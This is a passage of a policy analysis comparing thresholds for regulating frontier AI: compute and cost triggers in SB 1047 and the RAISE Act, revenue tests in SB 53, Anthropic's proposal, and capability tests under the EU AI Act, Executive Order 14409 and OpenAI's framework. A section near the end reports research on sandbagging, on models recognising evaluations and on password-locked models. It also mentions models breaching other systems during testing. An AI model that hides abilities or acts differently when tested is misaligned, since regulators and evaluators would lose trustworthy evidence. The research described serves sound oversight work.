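At $2 an hour, every model above 10^26 FLOP also costs more than $100 million, so the cost condition exempts none of them. Below about $1.44 an hour, a model can exceed 10^26 FLOP and still cost too little for the law to cover it, and the effective compute threshold rises as the price falls further. For fine-tuning, the thresholds are 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. That much compute costs about $42 million at $2 an hour, so the cost condition makes no difference until the price falls below about $0.48.

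The training cost also depends on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. A developer that achieves 60% of peak speed instead of 40% needs only 46 million chip-hours and spends $93 million, which would have put a model just above 10^26 FLOP outside SB 1047. An H100 also runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer that trains in that format and still achieves 40% of peak speed would spend about $70 million. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for 10^26 FLOP was also $70 million, which is half the figure in the worked example and below the threshold. A skilled engineering team could therefore have avoided the law by using its chips efficiently, without making the model any less capable.

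The $100 million condition also limited the state agency's power to lower the FLOP threshold. If the agency had concluded in 2027 that models trained with 10^25 FLOP were dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, those models would still have been exempt, because training one costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. At that price, the agency could not have lowered the effective threshold below 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The inflation adjustment would have made this problem worse by raising the dollar figure even in years when computation got cheaper.

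### The objections and the veto

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener that the $100 million condition was "largely meaningless". It claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely had training costs above that figure, and noted that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million to fund training. But the condition applied to the cost of training one model, so a startup that had raised $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of it on computation for a single model to cross the threshold. The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, which then had a FLOP threshold but no cost condition. Wiener added a cost condition two weeks later.

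The bill also tied fines to the cost of computation. According to Andreessen Horowitz, the state could seek up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $140 million training run above, the maximum fine would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) raises different objections. The cost of a training run is not always clear, and a regulator checking it would have a reason to go through companies' accounts. The letter also objected that the cost condition would treat competitors unequally. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP when chips cost $2 an hour. The computation costs about $167 million, so the law covers the model for as long as it remains in use. If a rival trains an identical model after the price has fallen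 to $1 an hour, the computation costs $83 million and the rival has no duties under the law.

Exempting the rival makes sense if the law aims to spare companies with little money, but not if it aims to guard against dangerous models, because the two models are equally dangerous. The cost condition measured the developer's resources as part of defining a dangerous model, and falling prices would have made those two aims conflict.

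Newsom (2024) raised a broader objection in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, writing that the main question was whether to base regulation on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. He thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive.

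Newsom's first complaint about SB 1047 applies to any measure of size, including the one in SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 still starts from 10^26 FLOP and adds a condition based on the developer's size. The bills differ most in what they demand of developers. SB 1047 would have required safeguards and forbidden some releases, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information. A crude threshold is easier to defend for these lighter duties, as Heim and Koessler had argued.

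### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a more detailed cost test than SB 1047's. The bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "compute cost" as the cost of the computation in a model's final training run, at average published US cloud computing prices when training began. This definition settled two points that SB 1047 had left open, by excluding earlier experiments and abandoned runs and by preventing developers from using lower prices abroad.

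A model counted as a frontier model if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million. A smaller model distilled from one above both thresholds also counted if its own compute cost was above $5 million, with no FLOP minimum. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation rule could have reached models well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

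The definition of distillation covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate given examples, and only where the new model was smaller than the original and had similar capabilities. A developer could therefore have argued that its model was too large or too weak to count as distilled. Deciding whether it was too weak would have required testing its capabilities, which a cost threshold normally makes unnecessary.

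The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on the computation for such models. A single full-sized frontier model cost more than that, so the spending test made a difference only to companies that had trained nothing but distilled models. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had no duties until it had trained 17 of them. So the $5 million threshold would mostly have affected the leading developers' own smaller models, and a newcomer that cheaply distilled a leading model would usually have had no duties.

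Under the bill, if a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took over the duties. Universities were exempt for academic research.

The same bill required large developers to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

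### How California's language replaced it

Governor Kathy Hochul would not sign the bill without changes. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her opening offer to the legislature copied SB 53 almost verbatim, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The legislators recovered some of their provisions, including the 72-hour reporting deadline (California allows 15 days), but lost the cost test and the ban on releasing unsafe models.

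Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and she signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The original bill was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on 19 March, so New York may have had a training-cost threshold in law for about eight days. There is no sign that anyone enforced it, and no regulator has real experience of applying such a test.

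The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the old article. It kept the FLOP threshold but removed the cost condition and the distillation route. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

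New York replaced its cost test with a revenue test because the governor wanted the state's law to match California's, not because the cost test had failed. Until July 2025, California's SB 53 defined a large developer by training compute alone. *CalCompute* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, then proposed adding an annual revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Wiener had given the same reason for the cost condition a year earlier. By September 2025 the revenue threshold was $500 million.

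Revenue is easier to use for that purpose because a company already calculates it for its accounts and knows last year's figure before it starts training. Nobody has to estimate an average chip price or decide which training run was the final one. Falling chip prices also don't change the revenue condition, although they still make 10^26 FLOP cheaper to reach.

### What the revenue condition does

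In California and New York, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has some duties regardless of its revenue. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires it to publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report need only cover basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

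The $500 million revenue condition adds the more demanding duties. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its own capability thresholds and security practices. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models. A company with a 10^26 FLOP model and $400 million in revenue therefore has to publish which languages the model supports, but not the results of its risk assessments.

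New York's penalties widen this difference. The amended RAISE Act lets the attorney general seek the $1 million and $3 million fines only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and report incidents, but the penalty clause sets no fine for them if they don't.

The revenue figure covers the developer, any company that controls it and any company it controls, so a rich parent cannot avoid the additional duties by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. A minority investor's revenue generally does not count, because the investor does not control the developer. The figure includes all revenue, not only revenue from AI, so a supermarket chain would be a large developer as soon as it trained its first frontier model. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer whose revenue rises from $50 million in one year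 to $900 million in the next takes on the additional duties only in the third year.

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same $500 million figure, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress also divides developers into tiers. None of these thresholds measures danger, and California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings. It described the aim as tracking the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, and warned that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. If they do, the state would need further legislation.

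According to City & State, a revenue test misses two groups. Many AI developers raise very large sums from investors long before they sell anything, and Chinese companies tend to have lower revenue than their American rivals. The cost test would have covered more of both groups, but only companies that had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or had spent more than $100 million on distilled models.

A revenue threshold can also miss developers that release their models for anyone to download. When other companies run an open model and charge for it, the revenue goes to them, not the developer. A developer could have millions of users and still fall far below the $500 million threshold. Meta is an exception because its advertising revenue puts it above the threshold regardless of what it earns from its Llama models.

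### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further than SB 53 and make the company itself the main object of regulation. Their paper came out in July 2025, between the veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53, and Ball wrote it before he joined the White House science office. They propose covering a company if, for example, its annual spending on AI research and development or on computation exceeds a certain amount. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products change too quickly for lawmakers to regulate one by one.

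They accept proxies in principle but argue that training compute is a poor one and is getting worse. They think o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, was probably well below SB 1047's threshold, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A spending test would cover OpenAI, so a regulator could ask about o1-mini without having to show how much compute was used to train it.

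They also think that training compute will become harder to define in law. The definition would have to say whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved copy, and whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning while people use it. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. Legislators can settle such questions, but different states may settle them differently, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to choose the interpretation that exempts it.

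Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that do not belong to any one model. An employee could sabotage a company's internal safety systems, for instance, or a thief could steal the algorithms behind its next model. Rules that cover all of a developer's activities can address these risks directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand new risks. They count only five to ten companies working at the frontier in the United States, and the newest risks are likely to appear there first.

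This is a good argument for early warning, but it is much weaker once a dangerous ability is well understood and cheap to reproduce, because a small or foreign company could build a dangerous model without appearing on the regulator's list. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other rules on particular models and uses. A state that adopted only the company test would need another way to deal with the small, specialised models Newsom warned about.

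SB 53 is only partly the kind of law Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. Its revenue condition describes a company, but it applies only to companies that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and most of the duties concern those models. A high-revenue developer's smaller models are still not covered. Disputes over how to count FLOP also remain, because the count still decides whether a company is a frontier developer. Requiring both conditions makes the group of large developers smaller than either condition would alone, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to replace the FLOP count with something that covers more of what a leading company does.

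Revenue measures how well a company sells its products, but a laboratory can develop a very capable model before it sells anything. Spending on research and computation is more closely tied to the activity that creates the risk. A spending threshold would also cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers, though it requires a definition of AI research that accountants can apply.

### Anthropic's combination, and the argument about startups

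Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, combines these ideas. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed the proposal mainly to the US federal government. It would cover a developer that meets both of these criteria:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

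The dollar amounts would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. According to the framework, dangerous models may eventually need fewer FLOP, and a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

The "or" in the second criterion closes part of the gap that City & State described. A laboratory with no sales but a research budget above $1 billion would be covered, as would a company that gives its models away but spends that much developing them. But the budget threshold is high enough to exempt a developer that spent $600 million a year on research and earned $300 million from AI, even though it could pay for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at $140 million each.

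Counting only AI revenue is fairer to a large company with a small AI business, but harder to calculate. If a search engine uses a language model to improve its results, someone has to decide how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI. California avoids this problem by counting all of a company's revenue.

Anthropic's FLOP threshold is one-tenth of California's, and the duties it proposes are much heavier. Covered developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and give an outside evaluator access to their most capable models. Every six months, they would also have to produce a risk report covering all the models they offer to the public. This reporting requirement is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend, because it would also cover a company's smaller models.

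| Law or proposal | Model condition | Company condition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computation | None |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | The same, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models |
| SB 53 with the July 2025 committee amendments | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million in annual revenue |
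| SB 53 as enacted, and the RAISE Act as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the additional duties |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October 2026 and put the company on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually cover startups.

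Sacks's objection is much stronger against a bill that relies on 10^25 FLOP alone than against one that keeps both of the June framework's criteria. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which many startups can already raise. But under the framework, a startup that crossed 10^25 FLOP would have no duties until it also earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research, and cheaper chips do not lower either figure. Some young companies do grow that large, and the framework would then cover them, but they would no longer be the small firms that Wiener had promised to leave alone.

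The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, uses no FLOP count, training cost or revenue figure, so companies can't stay just below a threshold or argue about how to calculate one. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, and a company that has not signed it has no commitments under it, however large or dangerous its models are.

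## How does a trigger based on tested capability work?

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks. Triggers based on FLOP, training cost or revenue depend instead on how the developer made the model or how large the developer is. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wanted regulation to follow a system's actual risks, and Anthropic has suggested that a capability threshold might eventually make sense. Versions of this trigger already exist in the EU's AI Act, in a US executive order of June 2026 and in developers' own safety policies.

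### Turning an ability into a threshold

Testing a danger directly would mean letting the model cause the harm, so testers use safer substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work or a practice network to hack. These are still proxies, though closer ones than FLOP. A model might break into a practice network that has no security staff but fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion. It might also answer hard questions about virology but be little help to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying.

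The threshold also needs a score, and scores vary by chance. Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of 40 hacking tasks. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% will usually score between about 35% and 65%, so whether the law covers it depends largely on chance. With 160 tasks the range narrows to about 42% to 58%, but good tasks are expensive to write, particularly if each would take a human expert several days to complete.

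The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. The number of attempts alone can change the result completely. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Testing a model with a single attempt can understate its capability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a chance above 99% in 100. Hackers can usually tell whether a break-in worked and try again if it didn't, so the higher figures are more realistic for them. Testers can also give the model better tools and more time to reason. They need to test a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses every dangerous request will score zero whatever its abilities.

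Someone must then decide who runs the test and when. The developer knows the model best and has the easiest access to it, but may save money if the model scores low. An outside tester has less reason to want a low score, but usually gets less time with the model. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that several groups should help set thresholds, but disagreed about exactly how to set each type and what role training compute should play.

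### The EU's definition

The AI Act already uses capability as its basic criterion for systemic risk. A model is classified as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training it with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. As Article 51 is worded, a provider whose model used less compute but performed as well as the most advanced models would also have to notify the Commission.

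That provider would find it hard to know. Suppose the best model completes 80 of 100 difficult tasks and a rival completes 76. The Act does not specify whether 76 matches 80 or which tasks to compare, and the answer could change with each new release.

For models below the FLOP threshold, the European Union gave the Commission a power of designation in Article 52. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

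- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results from benchmarks and capability evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model;
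- the number of registered end users.

Of the annex's criteria, only the benchmarks and evaluations measure capability directly. Article 51 also covers models with an equivalent impact, so the Commission could designate a less capable model because many businesses rely on it. The annex gives no weights and, apart from the 10,000 business users, no cutoffs, so a provider can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model. This makes it harder to plan but also harder to avoid the rules, because a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure it has escaped them. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

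The Act also allows a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP to rebut the presumption by showing, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious candidate is a company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and got mediocre results, which could submit its test scores alongside those of the leading models. Llama 3.1 405B is a harder case. Newer models have overtaken it, but it is unclear whether being out of date counts as a specific characteristic.

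As of December 2026, there appears to be no public decision on a designation or a rebuttal. An unannounced rebuttal could have succeeded, since notifications are not public. In an internal document from early 2026, the Commission put off work on the criteria for designating models but kept the review of the compute threshold on its agenda, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The EU therefore has a capability definition but relies on FLOP in practice.

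The European Commission now has a procedure for testing models itself. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (European Commission, 2026), in force since 10 August, covers how providers must give access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. If officials use this procedure to examine models already in the upper tier, they will learn which tests separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Regulators would need that knowledge to set a future capability threshold.

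### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

The United States went further towards a test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes this decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

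The order contains no FLOP count, training cost or revenue figure. A model qualifies if it is good enough at hacking, regardless of its size, its cost or the size of the company that made it. The order is narrower than Biden's, whose definition included help with biological weapons. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was bad at hacking would fall outside the new order.

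Crossing the threshold has a mild legal effect. The order required officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days come before the release to partners. Under the order, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

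The administration finished the framework on time, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) included which models the framework covers among the questions that still had no public answer.

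The framework's definition of a covered model is known only from people briefed on the White House meetings. In Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe it as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and say the framework doesn't clearly define either of those last two terms. A source in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The NSA's classified threshold may be more precise, but a company that hasn't seen it can't check whether its models are covered. "State-of-the-art" also requires comparing a model with others that keep improving, which is what makes the EU's definition hard to apply.

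The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This weakens it as a capability trigger, because an open model that hacks as well as a closed one is at least as dangerous, and its developer cannot take it back. The exclusion may be sensible for reasons unrelated to hacking ability, such as the government's wish to encourage open development.

### What happened before the threshold existed

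The government began to act on models' capabilities while officials were still working on the benchmark. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in early July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order states. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that no public standard governed the decision.

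A published threshold would address much of that complaint, which is about process. A developer could see in advance which abilities would bring restrictions, and a court could ask whether officials had applied the same standard to the developer's competitors. Without a published threshold, a capability trigger gives officials wide discretion. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, relays critics' warning that the government may be quietly choosing who gets a head start. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it.

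People also disagree about who should do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was the government's main testing unit for AI. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead the evaluations, and objects that the order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and gives the established evaluators only a supporting role. Officials instead told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The pause leaves outside researchers with fewer results to check. Relying on intelligence agencies makes sense for a cyber benchmark, since the NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, but less sense for testing biology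 or whether models can escape their developers' control.

### The thresholds developers set for themselves

The leading developers set capability thresholds before governments did. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. In hacking, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the Critical threshold if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

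To test whether a model reaches the High level, OpenAI has used problems from hacking competitions, known flaws in real software, and attacks on an imitation company network. It treats strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards suited to that level.

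In practice, it can be unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI first applied the High level for hacking in February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definite proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. Astra followed seven months later and was, according to Axios, the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI released it. The 2025 rules would have required the company to conclude that it had suitable safeguards, but did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

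These private thresholds now have some legal force. California's SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they publish and requires them to publish their reasons within 30 days of making a material change to one. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, much as Heim and Koessler wanted. This lets legislators avoid choosing a score that may soon be out of date. But two companies with equally dangerous models can set different thresholds and both comply, and a company under commercial pressure can raise its threshold as long as it explains why.

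| Decision | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ability | General capability, compared with the most advanced models | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| What score | None published | Classified | Written descriptions, supported by internal tests |
| Who decides | European Commission | Director of the NSA | OpenAI's leadership |
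| What follows | Full duties for systemic risk | Voluntary access for the government | Safeguards before release; at the top level, a halt until suitable safeguards exist |

### Results that come after training

A capability test comes too late to trigger precautions that are needed from the start of training, such as protection against theft. It can also come too late to prevent accidents inside the company. Nolan reports that by early August Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A duty that starts only after a test is finished would have started too late to prevent such incidents.

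The White House framework leans towards late testing. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release, according to Axios. Testing such a version gives the most accurate picture of what customers will get. But a company's employees may have been using the model for months by then, and the framework limits their access only during the review.

Developers can partly solve this by testing the model at intervals during training. A 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required a full assessment whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold since the last assessed model, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. A law could also require developers to treat a successor as at least as capable as the model it replaces and to apply the same precautions from the first day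 of training. Both approaches work best for companies that already have a dangerous model. When a newcomer starts training, a regulator can know only who the company is and how much compute it plans to use.

### Weak tests and models that recognise them

A high score is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that the testers did not find it with the effort they made. A developer that wants a low score can put less effort into testing, and an honest one may miss a technique that someone discovers a month after release. Heim and Koessler's estimate of the gains from post-training suggests that a model might become much more capable without a new pre-training run.

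The usual response is to set the legal threshold well below the dangerous level of ability. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex had a similar effect, because the company counted uncertainty as a reason not to release the model without safeguards. Under the EU's code of practice, evaluators should also match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. This is hard when the attacker is a government with a large budget, but a competent testing team can probably match criminals using commercial tools.

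A harder problem is that the model itself may perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when told to, underperform on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones. To do this without being told to, a model would first have to recognise that it was being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they ran more cleanly during emissions tests.

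Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a leading model won't notice a test, which removes one reason for trusting capability scores. The finding doesn't show that the scores are too low, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

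Further training gives testers a fairly good way to reveal an ability that a model is hiding. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A small amount of fine-tuning on good demonstrations was often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. Reinforcement learning also often worked when the researchers had no demonstrations but could score the answers. A regulator could therefore require testers to fine-tune a model before accepting a low score. Fine-tuning requires much deeper access than asking the model questions, and good demonstrations are unavailable for tasks that no human expert can do. The experiment also used models that people had trained to hide an ability, and a very capable model that chose to resist might be harder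 to unlock.

### Published scores and secret ones

If a regulator publishes the test, developers can train their models to score below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50 out of 100 published hacking tasks, the developer of a model that completes 55 could remove just enough skill on those tasks to lower its score to 48. The model would then escape the duties and remain nearly as good at hacking.

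A secret test prevents this, but companies cannot plan for it. A company deciding in January how to spend $140 million on computation would like to know whether the resulting model will face a government review in September, as would its investors and customers. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders cannot check the tasks for flaws. Relatedly, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

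Executive Order 14409 provides a partial remedy by letting developers ask during development whether a model is covered, much as tax authorities rule in advance on planned transactions. The order also allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers. But the remedy only helps companies with access to the process, and a ruling on a partly trained model may no longer hold when training ends.

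As a better compromise, a regulator could publish the kinds of hacking task, the scoring method, the number of attempts and the threshold, but keep the actual tasks secret and replace them regularly. Exam boards do something similar when they publish the syllabus, the pass mark and some old papers but keep the next paper secret. Developers could build their own practice version of the test and estimate how close their models were to the threshold. Some tasks would have to stay secret in any case, because a test built on an unpatched flaw in real software would show attackers how to exploit it. This approach costs more than a fixed benchmark, since somebody has to keep writing tasks that are difficult for the best models.

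### Who should have to take the test

Requiring every developer to take a capability test is a burden, even if the test is good. That burden was at issue in June 2026, when Joshua Achiam publicly criticised standards based on FLOP and Yo Shavit defended them as a protection for smaller models. Both have worked at OpenAI, and Shavit published research in 2023 on how governments could use records of computation to verify compliance with rules on large training runs.

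Shavit argues that the crudeness of FLOP thresholds, a common complaint, is an advantage. A developer whose model is far below 10^25 FLOP can tell from one multiplication that the EU's presumption doesn't apply. If tested capability were the only trigger, that developer would have to run the tests, or pay someone to run them, to prove that it had no further duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had made the same argument in 2024, after Newsom's veto, calling compute thresholds "the best tool we have to reduce the burden of AI regulation".

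Mertens and colleagues' analysis alone included 809 models from about two and a half years. One team testing each for a week would need more than fifteen years. Careful elicitation with fine-tuning takes longer than a week, and few people have both the skill and the security clearance for a classified benchmark.

The argument is weaker for a small model that is dangerous, because a FLOP threshold exempts its developer too. If somebody notices such a model, the Commission can designate it under Annex XIII without making every small developer take a test. Public benchmark scores, outside researchers or the scientific panel might reveal it, but a company that keeps its model private and never reports a score could go unnoticed.

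## What happens to a fixed line as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper?

Dangerous models small enough to fall below a FLOP threshold get easier to build every year. Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and the price of computation has usually fallen as well. How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date depends on both rates.

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given capability takes less training compute, and a is its yearly growth factor. If a is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^25 next year. Price-performance is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and p is its yearly growth factor. If p is 1.4, a dollar buys 40% more computation each year.

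### How fast the required compute falls

For some years, most people used a 2024 estimate based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that estimate had the pre-training compute required for a fixed level of performance halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute required fell by a factor *a* of about 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Earlier work on image recognition had found a similar rate, a halving every nine months.

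Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher and much less certain. Anson Ho collected them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and found error bars ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, and benchmarks go out of use too quickly to show long trends.

One common method is to pick a level of performance, find each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and measure how quickly the record falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for many levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and found, using a weighted average, that the compute required halved every two months. But each level has only a handful of models, so the results for individual levels are erratic. Ho points out that one level implied a 30,000-fold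 reduction per year, and gives the median as 16-fold.

Another method fits an equation to many models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from different tests on one scale and finds that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × log10(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the gain from ten times more compute, which the paper estimates from families of models that share a training recipe. The remainder, b, measures how good the recipe is. If b rises by some amount each year, the same capability needs less compute, and

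a = 10^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

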